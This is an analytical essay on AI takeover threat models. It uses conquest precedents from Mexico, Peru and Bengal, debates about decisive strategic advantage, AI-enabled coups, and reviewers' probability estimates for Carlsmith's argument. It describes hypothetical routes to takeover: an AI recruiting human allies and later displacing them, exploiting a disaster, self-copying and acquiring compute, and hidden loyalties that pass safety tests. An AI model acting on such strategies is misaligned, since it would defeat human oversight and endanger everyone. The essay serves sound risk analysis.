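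Small groups have often gained power over much larger societies by finding allies, by exploiting opponents' weakness, or both. Some writers on AI treat these successes as evidence about what an AI could do.

### Kokotajlo's precedents

In a later review of his own essay on the conquistadors, Daniel Kokotajlo says that what he calls the "China argument" rests on a mistaken model of conquest. According to this argument, China is far more capable than any individual human but can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to do so.

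*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three European commanders of the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about its opponents and is quarrelling internally. He thinks it needs better technology and cunning than its opponents, but not much better.

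Kokotajlo explains how this is possible in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. A conqueror can beat or win over one group, recruit from it, and use the larger force against the next, so he doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. People also join because they expect others to join. Kokotajlo therefore regards military takeover as a largely diplomatic process, in which the conqueror persuades more and more people to obey him.

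Kokotajlo suggests that if AI takeover worked like this, better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough. Such a takeover would not require swarms of microscopic robots or an AI that could persuade anyone of anything.

### Mexico, Peru and Bengal

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and recruited others who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital as a guest, took the emperor hostage and governed through him for several months. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. But the men he had left in the capital massacred some Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled.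 The Spaniards fled in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses.

Cortés recovered because Tlaxcala, an independent state and old enemy of the Aztecs, took him in. By Kokotajlo's figures, he began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. At most one attacker in 80 was therefore Spanish. Even if steel and horses made each Spaniard worth ten local warriors, the allies would still have supplied at least eight-ninths of the army's strength. Yet Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without defeating them, so the Spaniards probably turned a stalemate into a victory.

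Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed people on all sides. Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated it. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this concession after reading three histories of the conquests.

Before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century narrative of the conquest of Mexico, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find, and he scored his predictions afterwards (*Predictions/questions about conquistadors?*, 2020). He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. Cortés had already ruled for months when the disease arrived, his Tlaxcalan allies also lost people and leaders to it, and the Aztec ruler it killed was succeeded by someone apparently just as able. But these estimates are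 one reader's guesses based on one old history, and if the true figure were near 10 per cent, Cortés would have lost about nine times in ten without the epidemic.

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with even fewer men, 168 soldiers, and the Inca Empire was much larger than the Aztec one. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed its emperor a few years earlier, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro and came with a largely unarmed retinue. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed thousands and captured Atahualpa. His army did not attack, perhaps because it feared for his life.

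Surprise was enough to capture the emperor, Atahualpa, but the Spaniards needed local help to rule. They gave orders through him, later killed him, allied with some Inca leaders and took the capital, Cuzco. Their puppet emperor, Manco Inca, then rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and the Spaniards did not end Inca resistance until 1572. According to the account Kokotajlo read, disease mattered in Peru mainly because it started the civil war and reduced the number of Inca troops.

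The East India Company, a British trading firm, depended even more on local partners when it conquered Bengal. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it, then conspired with the nawab's bankers and one of his senior commanders, Mir Jafar. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, roughly two-thirds of them Indian. The nawab had about 50,000, but Mir Jafar and other conspirators kept most of them out of the fighting. Clive lost fewer than 30 men, and the Company made Mir Jafar nawab.

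The cases compare as follows, with Albuquerque's included because Kokotajlo uses it to answer the objection about disease:

| Case | Outsiders | Local help | Existing weakness | Technical advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500, later 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Resentful subject peoples; smallpox from 1520 | Steel, horses, cannons, warships on the lake |
| Peru, 1532–72 | 168 at first | Inca factions and subject peoples | Epidemic and civil war | Steel and horses |
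| Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Local rulers and troops | Rivalry between states | Better ships; slightly better armour and cannons |
| Bengal, 1757 | About 1,000 Europeans | About 2,000 soldiers, plus commanders and bankers | A divided court and a declining Mughal Empire | Better-drilled infantry and field guns |

### Technology, allies and prior weakness

Factors such as technology and allies multiplied one another's effects, so asking what percentage of a conquest each accounted for is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. It is more useful to ask whether the conquest would have succeeded if one factor had been missing.

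The conquerors had local help in every case, and probably none of them could have kept control without it. A thousand Spaniards could not have besieged Tenochtitlan alone, and Clive could hardly have won if all 50,000 of the nawab's men had fought.

Epidemics weakened the opponents of Cortés and Pizarro, but Albuquerque had no plague or civil war to help him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. His success supports Kokotajlo's claim that outsiders can succeed without disease. But he attempted much less than Cortés and Pizarro, who took over whole empires while he seized strategic ports, so his success doesn't show that they would have won against healthy opponents.

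Technology is the hardest factor to judge. Kokotajlo calls the conquistadors' advantage modest, because some Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and their handguns were so slow to reload that the soldiers fought mostly with swords. After reading Prescott, he ranked horses first in importance, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added that the 13 ships the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory. But the Aztecs and Incas had no cavalry, steel or gunpowder, so others might reasonably call the advantage enormous.

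Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country much better. He infers that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. They had conquered other peoples before, and Pizarro consulted Cortés, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat.

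The East India Company's history suggests how much an opponent's political weakness matters. The Company fought the Mughal Empire from 1686 to 1690 and lost so badly that it had to pay a fine and ask for pardon. By 1757 the empire had broken up into provinces that were independent in practice, and the Company had to defeat only one of them. The comparison is imperfect because the Company's troops had also improved, but it is one of the few in which the same organisation attacked the same region under different conditions.

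Allies and prior weakness are also hard to separate, because outsiders find allies where a society is already divided. Cortés exploited the resentment of subject peoples and Clive exploited a court intrigue, and divisions of both kinds are common in history. This makes the coalition version of the AI argument easier to support than the version that relies on a catastrophe, because humanity has always had rival states and factions, some of which would welcome a powerful partner.

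### Failures, supporters and survivors

Three famous successes are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. When asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He argues that these hardly count as failed conquests, because there were no other empires like the Aztec and Inca empires for them to attack.

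But conquistadors also failed against people who had no empire. In 1517 Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition to Yucatán and killed about half its men. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, later took about 300 men into Florida, and only four returned. A commenter on *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* argues that the Maya were harder to conquer because they were already fragmented. Cortés and Pizarro had overthrown young, unpopular empires, each with a ruler they could seize. The commenter adds that the Portuguese achieved little of note in Japan, and even less in China for centuries.

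The world has no single ruler whom an AI could capture, and defeating one country would not automatically give it control of the others. But people everywhere share some computer networks, and one supplier's software may run in a hundred countries. An attack on that software could affect all of them, even though they are politically independent.

The conquerors also relied on the societies they came from, although Kokotajlo describes them as private groups that defeated states mostly without help from home. Cortés was disobeying his superiors, but he claimed to represent a great king, and he depended on ships, horses, weapons and recruits that other Spaniards had produced or trained. Settlers and officials then spent generations turning his victory into lasting control. An escaped AI would have no homeland to send reinforcements. It might be able to copy itself instead, but only if it could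 obtain computers to run the copies on.

Another difference is that the Incas did not know what the Spaniards wanted or could do, whereas people build AI systems, can test them before use and have been imagining their rebellion for a century. But AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may begin with far better information about people than Cortés had about Mexico. Kokotajlo accepts that an AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but thinks greater intelligence might serve it just as well.

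Each of these conquests also involved only part of humanity, with some humans replacing others as rulers. An AI would have to prevail over everyone, including people who had watched its earlier victories, which no human conqueror has ever done. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk asked why there has never been a world empire if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that large empires suffer from long distances, more languages and weaker loyalty. AIs might escape some of these limits, since copies of one system can communicate almost instantly, but the conquistadors provide no evidence about that.

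The commenter on Prescott argues that Cortés and Pizarro did not really conquer the Americas, because most people there came under effective European control only much later. Kokotajlo answers that the important moment is when the losers no longer have a realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. By this test, Bengal was never permanently lost, because British rule in India ended in 1947, 190 years after Plassey. Even a perfect analogy with Bengal therefore would not show that humans would lose control to AI permanently.

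The precedents refute the general rule that a force must be stronger than all its opponents combined before it starts, but we can't infer from them how probable it is that an AI could do the same.

### Could a short lead be enough?

A conqueror with a modest advantage has to use it before others catch up. In a gradual takeoff, with many AI projects learning from one another, no project may be able to keep such an advantage for long. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one could. He saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI or AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even if the arrival of advanced AI resembled the Industrial Revolution but happened 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano expected.

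His argument also starts from history. He compares armies by borrowing the Elo ratings that chess players use, in which a player with a lead of D points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Kokotajlo judges that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least this lead over the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples is Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. The comparison is generous to Germany, because an army sent back in time would soon run short of fuel and spare parts. Still, a 30-year lead in military technology would have been a huge advantage.

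Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been. An AI project might build such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, without having to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Spying might not prevent this, since the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and still took four more years to build its own. Money might not be an obstacle either, because investors and parent companies already support AI laboratories through years of losses.

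One objection is that rivals would join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends on a few talented people talking to one another, so pooling it would be harder than organising a trade embargo. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a key part of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose a typical project gains access to 10 new ideas a year and a leading company has 30 secret ideas, so its rivals need 3 years to catch up. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 100 ideas a year and catch up in about 4 months. To remain 3 years ahead, the company would need 300 secret ideas.

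Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. This corresponds to a world in which every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind provided 90 per cent of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

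Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of a few months or years would be enough during a rapid takeoff, and that such leads are fairly common. He gave up the claim that a project has a reasonable chance of keeping a lead that long as progress accelerates. When a commenter suggested that the essay's central claim had survived, he agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but said that the corrected reasoning supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to stay far ahead. The main exception is a project that does much of the work itself. He guesses that a corporation with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

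The withdrawal therefore supports one of the main doubts about the classical argument. It also brings the discussion back to coalitions. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a takeover of the American government, not a war against it. A company's AIs would first gain control of the company, which would then gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal methods.

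### When AI replaces the human allies

Taking over a government has always required many people. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running afterwards. Any of them can refuse or warn someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, so that a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy.

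They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later carry out a coup for the company. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at weapons design, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use it to increase their power until they can take over.

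Suppose, for example, that a plot needs 20 people to cooperate and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The probability that nobody does is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to three, that probability rises to 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent, though the plot might still fail for other reasons.

Such a coup would be a takeover by humans rather than by misaligned AI, and the two dangers call for partly different precautions. Making an AI reliably obey its owner reduces the risk of a misaligned takeover, but it also gives a would-be dictator what they need. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules against misuse, tests for secret loyalties, and wider access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

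A human coup could nevertheless turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on the report argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AIs to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep the AIs under control. The same commenter points out that AIs that captured a country and then handed it over as instructed would have given evidence that they were well aligned. A successful coup might therefore make the plotters more vulnerable to their AIs while giving people a reason to think the AIs obedient, although an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would also appear obedient.

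### Displacing the allies

The coalition version therefore needs a further step, in which the AI later displaces its human partners or makes them powerless. If an AI only helps a government or a company to dominate the world, those partners are still in power, and humanity as a whole has not lost control to AI.

Kokotajlo spends little time on this step. He imagines a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the side with the advisers wins and the AIs have "somehow" become the real rulers by the end. The AIs then use the humans who obey them to put down those who don't. The conquests give reasons to think this can happen, but they also show that it takes more than winning the war.

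Bengal is the clearest example. Once he was nawab, Mir Jafar owed the Company enormous sums and depended on its troops for his safety. The Company deposed him in 1760, replaced him with his son-in-law, fell out with the son-in-law, and restored Mir Jafar in 1763. In 1765, after another military victory, it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By then, eight years after Mir Jafar first became nawab, the Company no longer needed a powerful local partner. It used the tax revenue to pay a growing army, which had about 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century, most of them Indian.

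In Mexico, the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies and came to dominate the whole region, but one ally, Tlaxcala, received privileges that other peoples lacked. Although Tlaxcala lost its independence, the alliance may not have been foolish from its own point of view. An AI's human allies might get a similar settlement, with comfort and status but no final say.

The Company and the Spaniards could displace their partners because they had forces of their own. An AI adviser that had only its owner's trust would be much weaker, since the owner could stop taking its advice. It would be stronger if it also ran the army, the police and the computers that monitored them. AI-enabled coups matter to the coalition version because the plotters would have given an AI this kind of control and removed the people who might have helped them resist it.

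Misaligned AIs that take over with human allies must then displace those allies, and this extra step lowers the probability of an AI takeover. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a coalition of humans and misaligned AIs takes over the world and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance that the AIs permanently displace their human partners. The probability of an AI takeover by this route is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 per cent. The other 7 per cent covers cases where humans keep at least some power. Some of those might be terrible dictatorships, but they don't belong in an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI.

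The partners would also have some warning. Mir Jafar had no similar case to learn from, but a modern government knows that a powerful ally can become a master. It could keep control of essential equipment, use competing AI systems or refuse to dismiss its human soldiers. It is less clear that it would do so while a rival was threatening to overtake it. Tlaxcala allied with the Spanish despite the danger because it was already at war with the Aztecs.

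### Where the weakness comes from

An argument that relies on a weakened humanity has to include the probability of whatever weakens it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a sufficiently destructive war or pandemic while dangerous AIs exist. A takeover would succeed in 20 per cent of these cases, but in only 2 per cent of the others. The total probability of a takeover is then

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.038,

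or 3.8 per cent. If humanity were certain to avoid such a disaster, the figure would be 2 per cent. The disaster makes a takeover ten times more likely when it happens, but it adds only 1.8 percentage points to the overall risk, because it probably won't happen.

However, AI may itself cause some of the weakness. The Spaniards brought smallpox to Mexico without intending to use it as a weapon, and the epidemic that divided the Inca Empire probably spread from other Europeans before Pizarro arrived. In both places, contact with Europeans caused some of the weakness that helped the conquerors. Similarly, the spread of AI might increase the risk of war, help someone make a virus or damage the institutions that would have to respond. If so, estimating the chance of a disaster from the historical rate of wars and pandemics would make the total risk look too low.

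A misaligned AI would need at least a major strategic advantage, in Sotala's sense, to cause the disaster deliberately. It would also have to do enough damage to stop humans from resisting without destroying what it needed.

Exploiting a weakened opponent is harder for an AI than it was for the conquistadors, who could live off the land while epidemics killed their opponents. In a damaged world, an AI might lose the power stations, chip factories and engineers that keep its computers running. It would have to find a period when humanity was too weak to stop it but could still maintain its hardware, or already have robots that could do the maintenance. The more robots there are, the longer that period becomes, because an AI that no longer needs human workers can wait for a disaster that would once have destroyed it too.

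## Probabilities given by reviewers and forecasters

Historical cases can show that a weaker side sometimes takes over, but not how likely AIs are to do so. Several people have tried to estimate this likelihood by putting probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises. Their figures are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a track record. Their reasons are more useful, because each reviewer had to decide which steps of the argument were weakest.

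### Two surveys of the same argument

In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to read Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability that each premise would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did. A note on the form, which appears with the answers in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explains such probabilities as preferences between bets. Someone who thinks a claim is less than 10 per cent likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if the claim is true.

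Twelve reviews are public, two of them anonymous. The named reviewers include four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), the forecaster Eli Lifland and the AI researcher Neel Nanda. Carlsmith explains in the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Open Philanthropy approached some people because they had well-developed disagreements with the report, in either direction, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It did not prioritize mainstream machine-learning researchers. An average of the answers would therefore partly reflect whom Open Philanthropy asked.

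Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for a review by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2023, 21 of them answered nearly the same questions, plus one about whether splitting a claim into many stages misleads people.

The table gives the answers for the last three premises, which bear most directly on the decisive advantage. These premises are that misaligned power-seeking would cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion, that it would permanently disempower humanity, and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The last column multiplies the probabilities for damage and disempowerment.

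| Respondent | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 | Damage × disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 26% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 13% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 86% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 40% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 72% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 40% |
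| Soares (quick guesses) | 95% | 95% | 100% | above 77% | 90% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.15% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | 71% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 1% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 1.25% |

Soares's main estimate was 95 per cent for the last three premises combined. He gave separate figures only to make a point about method.

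### What the disempowerment premise does to the total

Carlsmith's total comes from multiplying his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. If he had given disempowerment the superforecasters' 5 per cent and left everything else alone, his total would have been 0.6 per cent. With Kokotajlo's 95 per cent it would have been 12 per cent. The premise that replaces the decisive advantage can therefore change the conclusion about twentyfold.

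In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent probability that a trillion dollars of damage from AI would lead to humanity's complete disempowerment. He explains that he doesn't think this outcome is a foregone conclusion, especially if takeoff is slow.

Comparing only the disempowerment figures can be misleading, because people factored their optimism about correction into different premises. The first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer, gave disempowerment 90 per cent and looks like one of the most pessimistic respondents. But this reviewer gave the damage premise only 10 per cent, expecting early warnings and corrective feedback to prevent serious damage. Multiplying the two figures moves this reviewer from third place among the fourteen rows to eleventh, below Aschenbrenner. Tarsney gave disempowerment a higher probability than Carlsmith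 did, but the product of his figures is lower because he was more hopeful about avoiding serious damage.

In his *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel found it hard to judge the two premises separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic, a bad economic policy or political unrest, and these would imply very different degrees of misalignment. He would rather have estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the damage premise was ambiguous. He added that AIs might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running their own successful economy and expanding into space much faster than humans.

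The surveys' estimates leave out scenarios in which AIs gain power without causing great harm on the way. The damage premise is false in those scenarios, so they add nothing to the product of the probabilities, however badly they end for people. Much of the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be left out for this reason. The figures are therefore better evidence about misaligned AIs that seize power, separately or together, than about institutions that stop needing people.

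Some low totals also depend less on the disempowerment premise than they seem to. Thorstad gave that premise 0.5 per cent, among the lowest figures in the table, but replacing it with Carlsmith's 40 per cent would raise Thorstad's total only from 0.00002 to about 0.002 per cent. His 0.1 per cent for the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, lowers his total more.

Garfinkel, too, thought the third premise was the main point of disagreement, and gave it a probability of 15 per cent. He did not know whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes, which engineers must work hard to prevent, or trousers that explode, which no sensible way of making trousers would produce. If people can easily make AIs that don't seek power, it hardly matters how much of an advantage a power-seeking AI would need.

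### Why correction looked easy to some and hopeless to others

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65 per cent for damage but halved his figure for disempowerment. He thought catastrophe required one of two quite specific conditions: a single AI pulling far ahead very suddenly, or many AIs deceiving people for years and failing in the same way. Otherwise, he thought, a misaligned AI would be one power among many, and its rivals would keep it in check.

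His example was China, which he described as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He wrote that it probably seeks power, but that competition and correction generally keep such agents under control. He expected defenders to have many specialised AIs of their own, for instance to stop hacking, and he thought it would be fairly easy to make one country's military AI fight another's. He added that people could attack the hardware AIs depend on, using a navy to stop chip shipments or missiles to destroy data centres. He also thought societies were too cautious about new technology rather than too reckless, for example when authorities suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

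Carlsmith replied that rival AIs could leave humans powerless even if none of them ruled the world, which was also the point of his chimpanzee comparison. He imagined powerful AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while no human institution could compete with any of them.

According to Carlsmith, humans could remain competitive by building aligned AIs as capable as the misaligned ones, or by relying on other strengths, such as simpler AI tools, existing armies and control of hardware. He thought the second approach would be temporary at best if AI kept improving. Controlling hardware would help humans less than Aschenbrenner supposed, because running a trained AI takes much less computing power than training it, and AIs could buy or steal access, or persuade people to grant it.

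Carlsmith also denied that the AIs would have to work together. Aschenbrenner had assumed that people would correct every attempt to gain power short of world takeover, but Carlsmith thought some attempts would go uncorrected. For example, an AI that had copied itself onto the internet and was quietly making money might become one of many problems that the world never solves.

This reply refutes the idea that rivalry is enough to keep humans safe, but it doesn't show that humans would be unable to compete. That would require misaligned AIs as a group to become much more powerful than people using all their tools, which is a strong claim about capability even if no single AI leads. Carlsmith conceded that with many AIs and a slower takeoff, he would expect humans to bargain in complicated ways with misaligned AIs that were not yet very powerful, rather than face a united AI side, and he called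 this a source of comfort.

Aschenbrenner's total is also very low partly because of how he divided up the question. His 20 per cent for disempowerment mostly covers only catastrophic cases. He then gave the catastrophe premise 50 per cent, partly because an AI that people allowed to take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. In his example, an AI that maximises economic output might do a lot of good but neglect opera. If the 20 per cent already excludes such mild cases, the 50 per cent discounts them again. Without that factor, his total would be about 1 per cent instead of 0.5. He noted that his views fitted the framework poorly here.

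At the opposite end, Soares says in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that much of his strategic thinking revolves around the decisive advantage. He thinks the main thing an AI lacks is good enough thinking. An AI that understood proteins well enough might design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then killed everyone at once, and it could hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. Its power would arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90 per cent correct does not produce machines that are 90 per cent as effective.

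It follows that very few AIs would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. AI might pass through that range in a weekend, so people would rarely get a useful warning. Carlsmith answered that technologies often have crude early versions. The first aeroplanes, for example, flew a few hundred feet, and none could cross the Atlantic until years later. He also found takeover stories harder to tell without microscopic machines, engineered diseases and unlimited hacking. But he had some sympathy with the narrow-range point, and was considering changing his disempowerment figure to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and total defeat.

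Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether a warning would prompt governments to act. Soares called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still not stop research on making viruses more dangerous. He argued that governments that couldn't stop a few academics were unlikely to stop an industry worth enormous sums. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling. But if an AI killed 50 million people and governments had to turn off the internet to contain it, he could easily imagine countries banning AI research and threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares accepted that such an event might be enough, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would do that much harm and no more.

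Soares and Aschenbrenner give very different overall probabilities, but both think disempowerment depends heavily on whether AIs gain something close to a decisive advantage. Soares expects them to gain one and therefore expects correction to fail, while Aschenbrenner thinks correction will usually work because a sudden leap by one AI is improbable. Carlsmith, whose figure lies between theirs, denies this connection.

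Among the other reviewers, Kokotajlo thought there were many ways that useful warnings could fail to come, and doubted that civilisation would respond well if they did come. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs, and to advantages humans might have other than intelligence. Thorstad gave a 98 per cent probability to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but doubted that disempowerment would ever be permanent.

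### Separating the cases with a decisive advantage

The survey asked for a single probability of disempowerment, covering scenarios both with and without a decisive advantage, so a respondent who gave a high number may have been thinking only of the classical scenario.

When Garfinkel asked whether he imagined humans losing their influence bit by bit, Carlsmith partly explained how he divided his own 40 per cent. He put most weight on two possibilities. In one, some AIs gain nearly all the power through something like a decisive advantage. In the other, misaligned AIs around the world gain power in many different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion. He was more optimistic about slower losses of influence, because people would have time to notice and organise. Because his 40 per cent includes scenarios with something like a decisive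 advantage, it does not measure how strong the argument is without one.

An illustration with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that, once misaligned AIs have caused serious damage, there is a 30 per cent chance that some AI has a decisive advantage, and that such an AI disempowers humanity 90 per cent of the time. If x is the chance of disempowerment in the other cases, a total of 40 per cent means that

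0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × x = 0.40,

so x is about 19 per cent. If the chance of a decisive advantage is only 10 per cent, x rises to about 34 per cent. In the first version, roughly a third of Carlsmith's overall 5 per cent comes from cases without a decisive advantage. In the second it is more than three-quarters. Nothing in the published figures settles which is closer to what he believed.

A very low answer is more informative, because it limits both kinds of case. If a decisive advantage leads to disempowerment 90 per cent of the time, someone who gives disempowerment 5 per cent can give a decisive advantage at most about 5.6 per cent. They also can't give more than 5 per cent to disempowerment happening without one. The superforecasters' combined answer is therefore hard to reconcile with either the classical argument or its replacements. A very high answer need not imply that disempowerment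 is very likely in both kinds of case. If a decisive advantage were 90 per cent likely and always led to disempowerment, Kokotajlo's 95 per cent would require only a 50 per cent chance of disempowerment in the remaining cases.

### The dispute over multiplying premises

Soares thought Carlsmith's method produced low probabilities almost automatically. If people try to seem reasonably unsure and give each step about 50 per cent, the conclusion of an argument with n steps gets a probability of about 1/2^n. Six steps give about 1.6 per cent, and three give 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between these figures, and Soares suspected it mostly reflected the number of steps. He called this the multi-stage fallacy.

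Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct. The mistake Soares had in mind is failing to raise the later probabilities after assuming that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, societies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. A competent one has a 20 per cent chance of serious damage and, after that, a 10 per cent chance of disempowerment. For an incompetent one the figures are 80 and 70 per cent. The probability of serious damage is then 50 per cent, and the probability that both happen is

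0.5 × 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.29.

The probability of disempowerment given the damage is 58 per cent. This is closer to the 70 per cent figure for incompetent societies than to the 10 per cent figure for competent ones, because a society that has suffered the damage is probably incompetent. A simple average of the two figures would give 40 per cent and put the probability of both damage and disempowerment too low, at 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent.

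Some reviewers had evidence of such a bias in their own answers. Garfinkel later wrote that he would have predicted a total of a couple of per cent and was surprised when his figures came to 0.4 per cent. He and Carlsmith were sympathetic to the idea that having so many steps had pushed the answer down. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44 per cent, but he gave 65 per cent as his overall estimate, partly for this reason. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that anyone can add conditions such as "and the laws of physics don't destroy the universe first". If forecasters are too modest to give any such condition more than 99 per cent, ten of them reduce the total by nearly a tenth.

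Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many independent parts. A prediction that on New Year's Day someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery, is improbable however it is split into premises. He said that an argument should be split where it naturally divides, and that if an underlying fact links several premises, such as a very fast takeoff or a generally incompetent civilisation, it should become a premise itself. He added that other factors seem largely unrelated. The difficulty of alignment, for example, need not affect estimates of when advanced AI will arrive.

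Carlsmith had also written a version with only three premises. It kept the premises about feasibility and the difficulty of alignment, dropped the one about incentives, and merged the last three into a single claim that misaligned systems, once deployed, would disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. His estimate was again about 5 per cent. Soares gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. His quick guesses for all six premises multiplied to 69 per cent. Doubling the number of premises therefore lowered his estimate by about 8 percentage points, while his three-premise estimate was 72 points higher than Carlsmith's. Most of their disagreement must come from their views of AI and society rather than from the number of probabilities multiplied.

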